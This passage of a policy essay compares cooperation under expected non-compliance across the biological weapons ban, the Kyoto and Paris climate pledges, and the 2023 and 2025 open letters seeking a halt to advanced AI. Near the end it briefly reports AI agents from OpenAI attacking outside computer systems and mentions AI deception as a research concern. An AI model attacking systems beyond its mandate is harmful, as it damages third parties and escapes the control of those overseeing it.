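Supporters of the renunciation can argue that it helped to establish a norm that no country should have these weapons, and that this norm restrained other governments even while the Soviet Union cheated. Most countries have joined the convention and most have never built biological weapons, but that alone is weak evidence that the norm restrained them. They may have decided, as the Americans did, that the weapons had little military value. The National Security Council's staff noted in 1969 that no nation was known to consider the weapons important to its security, and Britain gave up its own programme before the convention existed.

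Better evidence of the ban's effect would be records showing that a government wanted biological weapons but rejected them because of the ban. Without such records, one could compare countries with similar enemies and laboratories, some inside the convention and some outside, or look for programmes that ended soon after a government joined. Either study would have to account for governments that joined because they had already lost interest in the weapons. It would also have to count failures such as the secret programmes run in the 1980s by Iraq, which had signed but not yet ratified the convention, and South Africa, a full member.

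Soviet leaders went to great lengths to hide the programme, which suggests that they expected exposure to harm them. This is some evidence that the norm mattered, but it is weak because governments also hide weapons for military reasons. The secrecy may also have limited the damage, since other countries could not treat a breach they did not know about as permission to do the same.

The clearest benefit came after the breach was discovered. Because the Soviet Union had signed the Biological Weapons Convention, American and British leaders could demand that it keep its word instead of merely objecting to a dangerous policy. They did not gain access to the military laboratories, but American and European aid later helped convert the Biopreparat and agriculture ministry sites. Leitenberg reports that foreigners eventually gained access to these sites and were satisfied that the work there was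 legitimate and civilian. Outsiders would have had less reason to insist on compliance without the convention, and the United States would have been in a poor position to support the convention if it had not renounced biological weapons itself.

### Restraint that costs little

The best defence of Nixon's decision is that giving up biological weapons was the better choice whatever the Soviet Union did, the reverse of a prisoner's dilemma. If the Soviet Union complied with a ban, there would be no Soviet biological weapons for American ones to deter. If it cheated and used biological weapons, the United States would respond with other weapons. In both cases, keeping an arsenal would cost money, attract criticism and suggest to poorer countries that the weapons were worth copying. Nixon therefore didn't need to predict whether the Soviet Union would comply, although he did need to fund defences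 and intelligence in case it didn't.

The same advisers reached a different conclusion about chemical weapons at the same meeting:

| | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Advisers' main view of their value | Doubtful, even as a deterrent | Needed to deter a chemical attack |
| Expected response if an enemy used them | Conventional or nuclear force | Possibly chemical weapons |
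| What Nixon promised | To give them up entirely | Not to use them first |

Officials generally agreed that Soviet forces in Europe were better equipped for chemical warfare. Wheeler argued that if only the enemy had chemical weapons, American troops would have to wear protective gear all along the front while the enemy moved freely. Expected Soviet non-compliance was therefore a strong reason to keep chemical weapons but only a weak reason to keep biological ones. Nixon unilaterally renounced biological weapons, which the United States could give up with little disadvantage. For chemical weapons, where the disadvantage would have been greater, he promised only not to use them first.

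The United States gave up little by renouncing biological weapons, partly because it had nuclear weapons, so a country without them could not have relied on the same argument. It also gave up little because biologists in 1969 could not yet use genetic engineering to improve the weapons. The Soviet Union was betting that genetic engineering would make them more useful, and if it had been right, keeping Nixon's promise might have meant giving up much more. The Joint Chiefs also had a point about reversibility, since closing Pine Bluff increased the time needed to resume production from 30 days to years.

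The United States kept its chemical weapons much longer. President Ronald Reagan persuaded Congress to restart production, and George H. W. Bush cancelled the offensive programme only when a global treaty was in prospect. That treaty, which opened for signature in 1993, provides for the international inspections that the biological convention lacks.

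## Climate pledges from Kyoto to Paris

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding greenhouse gas emissions targets for industrialised countries and none for developing countries. The Paris Agreement of 2015 asks every country for a pledge but lets each decide how much to promise. Negotiators of both treaties expected some large emitters to refuse or fall short. They adopted binding targets at Kyoto anyway, but at Paris they weakened the treaty to keep those countries in.

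### Kyoto's binding targets

Kyoto's first targets covered 2008 to 2012. The United States was supposed to cut its emissions to 7 per cent below 1990 levels, and Canada to 6 per cent below. Negotiators had clear warning that the United States might refuse to join. In July 1997, five months before they finished, the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any treaty that bound rich countries without also binding developing ones in the same period, or that would seriously harm the American economy. The Clinton administration signed the protocol in 1998 but never asked the Senate to approve it. President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001, objecting that it exempted China and India.

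The US Senate would not accept emissions limits unless developing countries did too. Developing countries replied that rich countries had caused most of the problem, emitted far more per person, and had agreed in 1992 to take the lead.

The treaty survived the American refusal because it could take effect without the United States. It needed ratification by 55 countries, including industrialised countries responsible for at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States had produced about 36 per cent, so it could not block the treaty alone, but it could have if the threshold had been 65 per cent. Russia's ratification met the condition, and the treaty took effect in February 2005.

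Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol in 2002, but its emissions stayed far above its target. It announced its withdrawal in December 2011 and left a year later, about two weeks before the first commitment period ended. The environment minister, Peter Kent, said that meeting the target would have cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars, and that a treaty that did not cover the United States and China could not work. Kyoto's targets were legally binding, but a country could legally leave with a year's notice. A country that missed its target would have had to make up the shortfall, plus a 30 per cent penalty, in the next period, but it could avoid this by leaving or by refusing a target for that period, as Japan and Russia did.

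### Full compliance with modest promises

In *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the First Commitment Period* (2016), Igor Shishlov, Romain Morel and Valentin Bellassen examined the final figures and found that all 36 countries that stayed in the protocol and took part fully had complied. Nine of them emitted more than their targets allowed and made up the difference with credits and allowances from abroad. Together, the 36 countries emitted 2.4 billion tonnes a year less than their combined target allowed.

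Most of that success had nothing to do with climate policy. The study attributes about 2.2 billion tonnes a year to "hot air", the spare allowances of former communist countries whose industries had collapsed in the early 1990s, before the protocol was negotiated. The combined target was so loose that the group would have met it even if the United States and Canada had taken part with their actual emissions.

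George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom warned against reading too much into records of high compliance in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They measure the depth of an agreement by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. States can easily keep a shallow agreement, because breaking it would gain them little. High compliance may therefore show only that governments promised what they already intended to do, and does not show that a deeper agreement could work without enforcement.

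Kyoto partly fits this argument. Compliance was easiest where the targets required least, and Canada withdrew when its target became expensive. But some countries, including Japan and Spain, bought credits when they could have withdrawn too. Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr estimated in *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* (2012) that taking on a target reduced a country's domestic emissions by about 7 per cent. A record of kept promises, whether a country's or an AI developer's, should be judged against what would have happened without them.

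### Pledges that each country chooses

In 2007, between the two treaties, the European Union promised to cut its emissions to 20 per cent below their 1990 level by 2020 whatever others did, and to 30 per cent below if other developed countries made comparable cuts and the more advanced developing countries did their share. It never judged that others had met the condition, so the larger promise never took effect. The offer apparently failed to persuade other countries to do more, but the Union reached the larger target anyway. Its emissions in 2020 were about 31 per cent below the 1990 level, partly because of the pandemic.

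The Paris Agreement dropped the attempt to bargain over each country's share. Every country submits a pledge, called a nationally determined contribution, and is expected to submit a more ambitious one every five years. *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016) describes the review process. Experts check each country's progress towards its own pledge, and other governments discuss it. All the parties also periodically assess whether their combined efforts are enough, but no one can penalise a country for missing its pledge.

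This design was partly a response to the American Senate. Barack Obama's administration wanted an agreement it could join without a Senate vote, which ruled out new binding targets. On the last day of the talks, American lawyers noticed that the final text said developed countries "shall" adopt economy-wide targets. The organisers changed the word to "should", treating the original wording as an error, and the conference adopted the agreement that evening. Negotiators expected the United States to reject a stronger treaty, so they settled for a weaker one it could accept.

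Many developing countries make a modest unconditional pledge and a larger one that depends on foreign money or technology. According to IISD, a sustainable development research institute, the UN's 2025 assessment projected warming of about 2.5°C if countries kept only the unconditional pledges and 2.3°C if they also kept the conditional ones. These conditions are mostly requests for help, whereas the European Union's condition was comparable effort from others. Conditional pledges show richer countries what their money might achieve, but a pledge that doesn't specify the amount needed is hard to hold anyone to.

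In *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining* (2018), the economist Bård Harstad models why countries that choose their own pledges might promise more than they would do anyway. Each country proposes its own contribution, and the pledges take effect only if every country accepts the whole set. Nobody knows exactly how much delay the others will tolerate, so a country that offers too little risks a refusal. Each country therefore takes some account of the others' interests, but not enough for the pledges to add up to the best outcome for the group. The model probably makes the Paris Agreement look more effective than it is, because no country there could realistically reject another's pledge.

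### Does review make people do more?

Barrett and Dannenberg tested pledge and review on 195 students in Magdeburg, in groups of five. Each student had 5 black chips worth 10 cents each and 15 red chips worth €1 each, and could keep or contribute them. Every chip contributed paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If a group contributed 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, each member lost €20. Each chip beyond 50 reduced the chance of that loss by two percentage points, which was worth another 40 cents to each member. Contributing a red chip beyond the first 50 therefore cost its owner €1 and returned 45 cents, but paid the group €2.25 in total. This made the game a prisoner's dilemma, which is how many economists see the climate problem.

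Each group set a target, each member announced a pledge, and the members then contributed in two stages. Neither the target nor the pledges were binding. In three of the four versions, the students also graded one another, either after the pledges, between the two stages, or at the end.

Review raised pledges, and in two of the three versions it also raised targets, but it had much less effect on contributions. The largest difference came when students graded one another at the end, which could affect contributions only if they expected the grades. Contributions were then 19 per cent higher than without review, and the average chance of catastrophe was 62 per cent instead of 84. With only about ten groups in each version, a difference that large could easily be due to chance (*P* = 0.112). Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that review may help a little and does no harm, but that countries need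 other measures as well.

The experiment also shows how one person's non-compliance can spread. Eleven of the 39 groups contributed at least 75 chips, and six contributed 50 or fewer, which made the loss certain. Failed groups had an average of 1.7 members who gave five chips or fewer in the first stage, while successful groups had almost none. Members who had been willing to cooperate saw this and gave less in the second stage, so the free riders reduced the total by more than the chips they withheld themselves.

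### Negotiating one rule for everyone

*Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation* (Schmidt and Ockenfels, 2021) compared three ways of negotiating, using 500 participants in Munich. In the main experiments, members of each four-person group had different amounts of money and gained different amounts from a common project. Under individual commitments, each person chose their own contribution, as in Paris. Under tailored commitments, the negotiators had to agree unanimously on a separate contribution for each person, as Kyoto's negotiators first attempted. Under a uniform commitment, everyone proposed a minimum contribution for the whole group, and the lowest proposal applied to all who had joined the talks.

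The researchers ran each design with and without enforcement. The figures are averages, as percentages of what would have been best for the group:

| What people negotiated | Promised, without enforcement | Contributed, without enforcement | Contributed, with enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual commitments | 65 | 34 | 45 |
| Tailored commitments | 25 | 34 | 48 |
| A uniform commitment | 78 | 52 | 83 |

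The uniform rule works by making each person's offer to give more conditional on the others giving more too. Nobody has to give more than they proposed, and the person with the lowest proposal can raise everyone's contribution by raising it. People contributed slightly more under an unenforced uniform rule than under enforced individual commitments. Individual commitments did badly mainly because, with enforcement, only 43 per cent of negotiations produced an agreement. When all four people were identical, so that equal shares were the obvious deal, individual and uniform commitments did about equally well.

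Individuals also promised more without enforcement, but gave less. They promised 65 per cent of the best contribution and gave 34 per cent, compared with 40 per cent promised and 45 per cent given under enforcement. A rise in pledges may therefore reflect weaker consequences for breaking them.

Schmidt and Ockenfels suggest a minimum carbon price as the uniform rule for climate policy, but they warn that if the lowest proposal applies to everyone, one country out of nearly 200 could reduce that price to zero. They therefore favour starting with a "climate club" of a few large economies and using trade charges and financial support to bring in the rest. AI rules would face the same problem, although a group of three developers is much closer in size to the groups in the laboratory.

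### How voters react to other countries' failures

Governments might abandon their pledges because voters resent paying while other countries do nothing. Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer tested this in *Commitment-Failures Are Unlikely to Undermine Public Support for the Paris Agreement*, with 3,000 people in China and 3,007 in the United States. They first gave randomly chosen groups different information about whether their own and other countries were burning more or less coal. Each person then chose five times between two possible climate agreements, which differed in features such as household cost and which large emitters took part.

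American and Chinese respondents preferred agreements that included more countries and more of the large emitters, so they cared what others contributed. But learning that others were burning more coal did not turn them against the initially most popular agreements. In one comparison, news that British coal use had risen reduced support for such an agreement by 12 percentage points, but support stayed above 75 per cent. Chinese respondents hardly reacted to other countries' behaviour. Americans who heard that other countries' coal use was rising were, if anything, less put off by the cost of an agreement, and those told about rising Chinese coal use were keener to include China.

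These results are encouraging but limited. Cutting coal use also makes local air cleaner, so people have a reason to support it whatever other countries do. More importantly, respondents had to choose one of two agreements, so news that made them less enthusiastic about both might not have changed their choices.

*Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change* (2014), by Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz, surveyed people in the United States and 25 other countries and found little support for restraining fossil fuel use only if other countries did the same. Respondents were more willing to shame polluting countries or impose economic sanctions on them, especially if those countries had broken a treaty. In later experiments, reported in Tingley and Tomz's *International commitments and domestic opinion* (2020), Americans were much more supportive of emissions limits in scenarios where their government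 had joined the Paris Agreement. Even a voluntary promise can strengthen support at home for keeping it, whether or not it influences foreign governments.

The surveys suggest that other countries' failures do little harm to public support, while the Magdeburg experiment suggests that free riders discourage cooperators. The students in the experiment could lose real money and see who had let them down, whereas the survey respondents paid nothing and knew little about what other countries had done. Company directors deciding whether to delay a valuable product are probably more like the students.

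### The two American withdrawals

The Paris Agreement removed the Senate's main objection to Kyoto, since China, India and other developing countries now made pledges too. President Donald Trump still announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, complaining that the agreement let China increase its emissions for years. The withdrawal took effect in November 2020. Joe Biden reversed it early in 2021, and Trump began a second withdrawal in January 2025, which took effect a year later. Other countries' inaction was probably not the main reason that the American politicians most opposed to climate action resisted it.

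No other country followed the United States out of the Paris Agreement after its first withdrawal. In September 2020, weeks before that withdrawal took effect, China pledged to reach carbon neutrality by 2060. Boston Review describes this as "a dramatic acceleration" of Chinese ambition, which seemed to bring the goal of staying below 2°C back within reach. The article does not treat the Paris Agreement as the main cause of rising ambition. China had its own reasons to act, including air pollution and a large clean-energy industry. Still, China, the largest emitter, was willing to promise more while the United States, the second-largest, was leaving.

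The aftermath of the second withdrawal looks worse. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), an independent assessment of governments' policies, says Canada and New Zealand are also rolling back their climate policies, although it does not show that the United States caused this. Many countries were slow to submit new pledges, and only about two-thirds had submitted them by October 2026. But the deadline was in February 2025, three weeks after Trump's order, so the American decision cannot explain why so many missed it.

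The direct effect of the American withdrawal is easier to estimate than its influence on others. ABC News' *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026) quotes the latest UN report's lead author as saying the change in American policy will probably add 0.1°C to warming by the end of the century. Climate Action Tracker puts the effect of removing the American targets at 0.06 to 0.07°C. American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's.

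### How far the pledges fall short

Each year, the UN Environment Programme compares what countries have pledged with what the Paris goals require. The October 2026 edition, summarised in Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), concludes that warming will now exceed 1.5°C, at least temporarily. To keep the excess as small as possible, with warming peaking at 1.7 to 1.8°C, global emissions would have to fall by 45 per cent between 2025 and 2035. If countries kept their current pledges in full, emissions would fall by 11 to 15 per cent.

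The UN report projects warming of 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies and 2.6°C if countries keep their pledges. Broken promises therefore account for about 0.2°C. The pledges themselves are the larger problem, because keeping them would still leave the world at least 0.6°C above the Paris limit of "well below" 2°C. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would have expected such weak pledges from an agreement that lets each country choose its own.

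Governments have made more ambitious promises for the more distant future. Climate Action Tracker estimates that warming in 2100 would be 2.1°C if countries also met their binding long-term targets, and 1.9°C if they met every target they have announced. Most current leaders will be out of office when those targets fall due. A government can therefore make an ambitious promise with few immediate consequences, and voters may have to wait 20 years to learn whether the government meant it.

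Even so, IISD reports that warming projections based on current policies have fallen since 2015 from just below 4°C to just below 3°C, although changes in method make the two figures hard to compare. It is also hard to say how much of the improvement is due to Paris. Solar and wind power spread faster than even optimistic forecasts predicted, partly because they became so cheap. But government support had helped to make them cheap, which is one way early movers help everyone. Brookings compares the process to a snowball, in which credible commitments attract investment, investment makes technology better and cheaper, and cheaper technology makes it politically easier for other countries to commit.

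### What partial compliance still achieves

A country that cuts its emissions limits warming even if others don't cut theirs, because warming depends on total emissions. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), which reproduces the UN report's summary, reports that five years of emissions at current levels add about 200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and raise peak warming by about 0.1°C. By that ratio, a country that avoids emitting a billion tonnes prevents about 0.0005°C of warming.

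Some of the benefit of emissions limits is lost through leakage, in which limits in some countries cause emissions to rise in countries without them. Barrett and Dannenberg describe two ways this happens. High-emitting factories may move to countries without limits, or lose business to competitors there. And when some countries burn less coal and oil, world prices fall and other countries burn more.

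Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion reviewed 25 modelling studies in *Would Border Carbon Adjustments Prevent Carbon Leakage and Heavy Industry Competitiveness Losses?* (2014). Typical estimates of leakage ranged from 5 to 25 per cent and averaged 14 per cent. If that average is right, a country that cuts its own emissions by 100 tonnes reduces the world's by 86. In these models, charging importers for the carbon emitted in making their goods reduced average leakage to 6 per cent. The European Union began applying such a charge to some imports in 2026, which shifts part of the burden onto non-compliers, as Caney suggests.

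Aichele and Felbermayr's results are more worrying. They found that Kyoto's targets reduced countries' domestic emissions but not the emissions from what those countries consumed, because imports of carbon-intensive goods rose. If so, leakage cancelled most or all of the benefit. Their data run from 1995 to 2007, when China was rapidly becoming the world's largest exporter, so it is hard to tell how much of the shift Kyoto caused. Neither study includes the benefit other countries get from cheaper clean technology, which could outweigh ordinary leakage.

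Climate change is not perfectly additive either. Ice sheets and coral reefs may have thresholds beyond which damage becomes irreversible. In the Magdeburg game, too, the first 50 chips did nothing to prevent the catastrophe. But nobody knows exactly where the real thresholds are, so each tonne of emissions avoided still reduces the chance of crossing one.

If AI risk worked like this, the company head's opening figures would be different. The chance of a mass-casualty attack might be 10 per cent if all three companies released their models, 7 per cent if one held back, 4 per cent if two did and 1 per cent if all three did. Holding back alone would then achieve a third of the possible benefit, and her rivals' refusal to join her would be a poor reason to release her model. In her actual figures it achieves only a ninth, because an attacker needs only one unsafe model and could use a rival's.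 The pessimistic version, in which lone restraint raises the risk to 11 per cent, is like leakage of more than 100 per cent, well above the usual estimates for climate policy. The climate record gives some support to acting alone against AI harms that add up, such as ordinary accidents, but much less to acting alone to keep a dangerous ability from attackers.

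## Open letters calling for a halt to advanced AI, 2023 to 2025

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI developers to pause for six months. In October 2025 it published a shorter statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms every human at nearly all mental work. Most signatories had no model to hold back and no power to make law. They only had to decide whether to endorse a halt that the leading companies would probably refuse, whereas the head of an AI company would have to decide whether to act alone.

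### What the 2023 letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable public model. The signatories asked every AI lab to immediately pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, while other AI research continued. They wanted the pause to include "all key actors" and to be verifiable by outsiders. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, and outside experts would check that labs followed them. The signatories also asked for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, and legal liability for harm caused by AI.

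One sentence of the letter allowed for refusal, calling on governments to impose a pause if labs could not arrange one quickly. This is roughly Hobbes's remedy, a power that can punish. But the signatories did not say what a single lab should do if its rivals kept going and governments did nothing. The call for all AI labs to pause could apply to the labs as a group or to each lab individually, and the phrase "all key actors" suggests the group.

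In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days later, the institute wrote that labs themselves would like a pause but "might feel competitive pressure" to continue. It thought a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure, in effect describing an assurance game.

By the time Fortune (2023) reported on the letter, more than 1,100 people had signed it, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. Pranksters added some false names before the institute tightened its checks. The letter's page now shows 31,810 signatures. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July 2023.

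### Signing without expecting a pause

Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signatories for *Why They're Worried*, a student project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They received 37 responses and spoke to 21 people. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause. One of them, the technology executive Alessandro Perilli, doubted that anybody who signed had expected one.

Some signatories hoped to give developers an excuse to be careful. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, thought the letter gave "some cover to companies for being cautious", but admitted that nobody could know whether they had slowed down. Others wanted to reach the public or regulators. Alan Winfield said that "a thousand signatures won't make a difference" but that regulators would.

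The signatories disagreed about the companies' incentives. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist, thought a pause was unlikely partly because companies didn't trust one another to stop, as in an assurance game. Perilli thought that people with a once-in-a-lifetime chance to build human-level AI would not let some researchers get in the way, which is closer to a prisoner's dilemma. The interviews can't establish who was right because they covered only signatories. They also took place after the letter became famous, so some signatories may have come to believe afterward that they had wanted the attention it received.

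A person can honestly endorse a request they expect to be refused, but several signatories did not want what they had endorsed. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. The signatures are therefore good evidence that many experts were worried, but not of how many wanted a six-month pause. In *Pause For Thought* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander similarly called the letter a watered-down compromise that people signed to support one or another of the positions behind it.

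### The pause debate of September 2023

Six months after the letter, Ben West invited essays on pausing AI for the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for discussing how to do the most good. In his introduction, *AI Pause Debate Week* (2023), West wrote that the letter was unlikely to bring about a pause but had drawn attention to the idea of slowing AI. According to Alexander, the organisers could not find anyone to defend simply asking companies to stop for six months. Most of the debate was about longer halts enforced by governments.

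In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), Nora Belrose predicted that some governments would stay out of a pause and invest heavily to overtake those that had joined. The researchers least concerned about safety would join labs in those countries, perhaps remotely, and others would run illegal labs on hardware rented abroad. Enforcement would get harder as that hardware became cheaper. If Belrose was right, a pause would move talent and money towards the developers it failed to restrain, much as climate policy is weakened when polluting industries move to countries with looser rules.

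David Manheim supported a moratorium but accepted part of this argument. In *What's in a Pause?* (2023), Manheim wrote that a halt by one company or country would not be credible without assurances and would favour "the least responsible actors". Manheim therefore endorsed an agreement among many countries and proposed that, to start one, every country immediately pass a law that would ban, from 2025, any AI system larger than GPT-4 unless an international body had reviewed it. Rob Bensinger's reply, *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"* (2023), also backed a multilateral agreement and called for a long pause because researchers had little idea how to make smarter-than-human AI safe.

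Manheim and Bensinger thus let expected non-compliance shape what they endorsed, but they still needed a way to deal with countries that would not join, above all China. Supporters of a pause hoped to deny those countries advanced chips. Alexander thought this would slow China a little, until its own chips were good enough.

The Future of Life Institute said its proposed six-month pause was too short for anyone to catch up. But it also said the reforms it wanted would take longer than six months. A pause short enough to keep rivals from catching up might therefore be too short to achieve much.

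Another objection was that chips would keep improving while companies were not training larger models, so they could make a sudden leap when the pause ended. People in the debate called this unused capacity a compute overhang. Suppose the computing power available for the largest models doubles every six months, and a company normally trains a new one every three months. Without a pause, the company would take two steps in six months, each using about 1.4 times as much computing power as the last. After a six-month pause, it would take a single step to twice as much computing power, and after a three-year pause, to 64 times as much. Researchers would have no intermediate models in which to find problems first.

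This objection applies even if everyone complies, because the letter restricted training but not chip-making. It is much weaker against a six-month pause than a three-year one, and rules on chips could weaken it further. A later essay, *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, argues that overhang hardly matters any more, because AI that does its own research will speed up progress far more than spare chips could.

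Belrose opposed even a pause that worked worldwide, because the powers needed to enforce it might lead to permanent global tyranny. Alexander recounts the exchange that followed. Manheim replied that most treaties do some good even when they miss their aims, and that none had yet produced a tyranny. He cited the bans on ozone-destroying chemicals and human cloning. But when another participant, Gerald Monroe, pointed out how many countries had built nuclear weapons, Manheim conceded that a full moratorium would be harder to get than he had argued. He also came to think that the two sides differed mostly in their predictions, and that people who expected AI to turn out safe opposed a pause. If so, forecasts about compliance divided them less than the essays suggest.

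### Karnofsky's partial pause

Holden Karnofsky came closest to the company head's problem in *We're Not Ready* (2023), published a month after the debate. "If it were all up to me, the world would pause now," he wrote, and he wanted the pause to cover chip production and new algorithms as well as training. But he expected a campaign for it to produce only a partial pause, perhaps with some countries staying out, or with rules so weak that only conscientious people would obey them. He was not sure this would be better than nothing.

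His answer depended on the kind of partial pause. He thought an American law against training larger models would probably be good if it had broad public support, even with weak enforcement and no sign of international agreement. Such a law would show other countries how seriously the United States took the danger. He thought a pause by executive order, which the next president would probably cancel, would be bad. He held both views with little confidence. He decided not to campaign for a pause and instead worked on policies under which companies would stop if their models became too dangerous.

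Karnofsky worried that people would take his silence for opposition, so he published his first choice alongside his second, much as Southwood recommends. He also disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. A reader may reasonably discount his reluctance to campaign for a pause, though his essay supports one much more than those interests would suggest.

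### What the companies did

No leading laboratory paused. Six months after the letter, Albergotti (2023) reported in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* that companies and consumers had only sped up their adoption of AI. Gizmodo (2023) compared the so-called pause to a starting gun. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected the letter to stop companies, which he thought were locked in a "race to the bottom".

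It is harder to say who failed to comply with the letter's exact words. An early version of the letter stated that OpenAI was already training GPT-5. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, denied this in April 2023 and said the company would not start for some time. But Google said in May that it was training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4. Alexander reports that most people in the debate expected companies to need more than six months of preparation before their next big training run anyway. A company could therefore have met the main demand for much of the period without changing its plans, and its compliance would have told outsiders little about its intentions.

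### Would the time have been useful?

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, later criticised the idea for a reason unrelated to compliance. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that slowing down "made little sense" in 2023 because developers could not have used the extra time well. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent, so studying them to make later models safe would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology.

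If Amodei is right, a pause in 2023 would have achieved little even if every developer had joined, because the company head's two figures, 10 and 1 per cent, would have been nearly equal for that pause.

Karnofsky disagreed at the time. He thought that researchers could already learn "a huge amount" from the models of 2023, and that protecting models from theft was a separate problem that would take years to fix. The signatories also wanted time for regulators and auditors, who could have started work without a model capable of deception. Unless companies had caught up afterwards, a delay in 2023 might also have pushed back the far more capable models of 2026, giving legislators the extra months when they needed them more.

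Amodei's argument is strongest against the letter's proposed six-month pause. That is little time to build a regulator, and safety researchers learn more from models that can misbehave. The argument is weaker against the letter's other requests, such as audits and liability. Amodei also had a commercial interest, since Anthropic was competing to build such models in 2023.

### The 2025 statement

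The second text, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, is a single sentence in which the signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the statement's release on 22 October.

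The first signatories were far more varied than those in 2023. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a later-dated copy of the launch announcement, lists the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders and several Nobel laureates. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* put the total at over 50,000 and called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. By August 2026 the institute reported 134,015 signatories.

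Signatories described their demand differently. Tegmark said that experts wanted to ban superintelligence. Stuart Russell, who had helped draft the 2023 letter, said that the statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Both readings fit the statement, because a prohibition that ends when developers can show their technology is safe works much like a licensing rule. The ambiguity probably helped attract such a mixed group, but it would cause trouble for anyone turning the statement into law.

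### Did the letters change anything?

Several people credited the 2023 letter with indirect effects. Tegmark, who organised it, considered it a success because it had helped his concerns gain mainstream acceptance, according to The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous "AI pause letter"*. Marcus, who signed it, gave it "some credit" for the greater attention to AI policy in *Six months after the Pause letter, AI is still erratic*, and noted that governments had begun to hold hearings. Given their roles, neither is a neutral judge. The letter also appeared two weeks after GPT-4 and four months after ChatGPT, either of which could have had the same effects.

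Studies of the press suggest that ChatGPT started the rise in coverage. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found a large increase in news about AI after November 2022, though its data cannot show what caused it. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) found that the number of articles about AI in Sweden rose sharply from January 2023, two months before the letter. Articles about short-term risks increased most, while those about the long-term risks that most worry the institute rose only modestly. The letter may still have changed what some journalists wrote about, but separating its influence from GPT-4's would require comparing daily coverage in March 2023.

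Opinion polls provide even less evidence about the letters' influence. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found broad support for regulating AI in a nationally representative American survey from 2023. The survey also covered slowing development and banning advanced AI. Support for regulation was higher among people who trusted the government and lower among those who trusted AI companies. The survey measured opinion that year but did not compare people who had heard of the letter with those who hadn't.

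The institute released a poll at the same time as the 2025 statement, so the statement could not have affected the results. According to Hardin, 64 per cent of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable, and 5 per cent supported the current, unregulated development. Tegmark concluded that 95 per cent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That does not follow, because the other 95 per cent could include people with no opinion and people who wanted only light rules.

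There is better evidence that some organisations used the 2023 letter. The Future of Life Institute reported within days that UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, had cited it when urging governments to apply UNESCO's AI ethics principles faster. The letter gave UNESCO an argument for something it already wanted. The European Union's AI Act was also under way before the letter, and the institute already supported it. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report very large training runs. The signatories had asked for similar tracking, but other people had proposed such rules too. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

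Although the first letter failed, Bengio, Russell and Wozniak also signed the second, which has over four times as many signatures. This is some evidence against the worry that an ignored call makes later ones less persuasive, but it isn't strong, because far more people were using AI by 2025 and the second letter had more celebrity support. It also shows only that people were still willing to sign. Whether companies and governments were still willing to listen is a harder test.

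By July 2026, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies had signed their own letter about pacing AI development (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Amodei, one of the signatories, attributes his change of mind to AI's growing role in building its successors and to an attack by a group of OpenAI's AI agents on outside computer systems. He does not credit the 2023 letter, though it may have made slowing down a more familiar idea.

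### A deadline or a condition

Both texts could serve as focal points, but they settle different things:

| | 2023 letter | 2025 statement |
|---|---|---|
| Who should act | All AI labs, or else governments | Unspecified, though a prohibition implies governments |
| What should stop | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Developing superintelligence |
| When it should start | Immediately | Unspecified |
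| When it may end | After at least six months | When scientists broadly agree it will be safe and the public strongly supports it |

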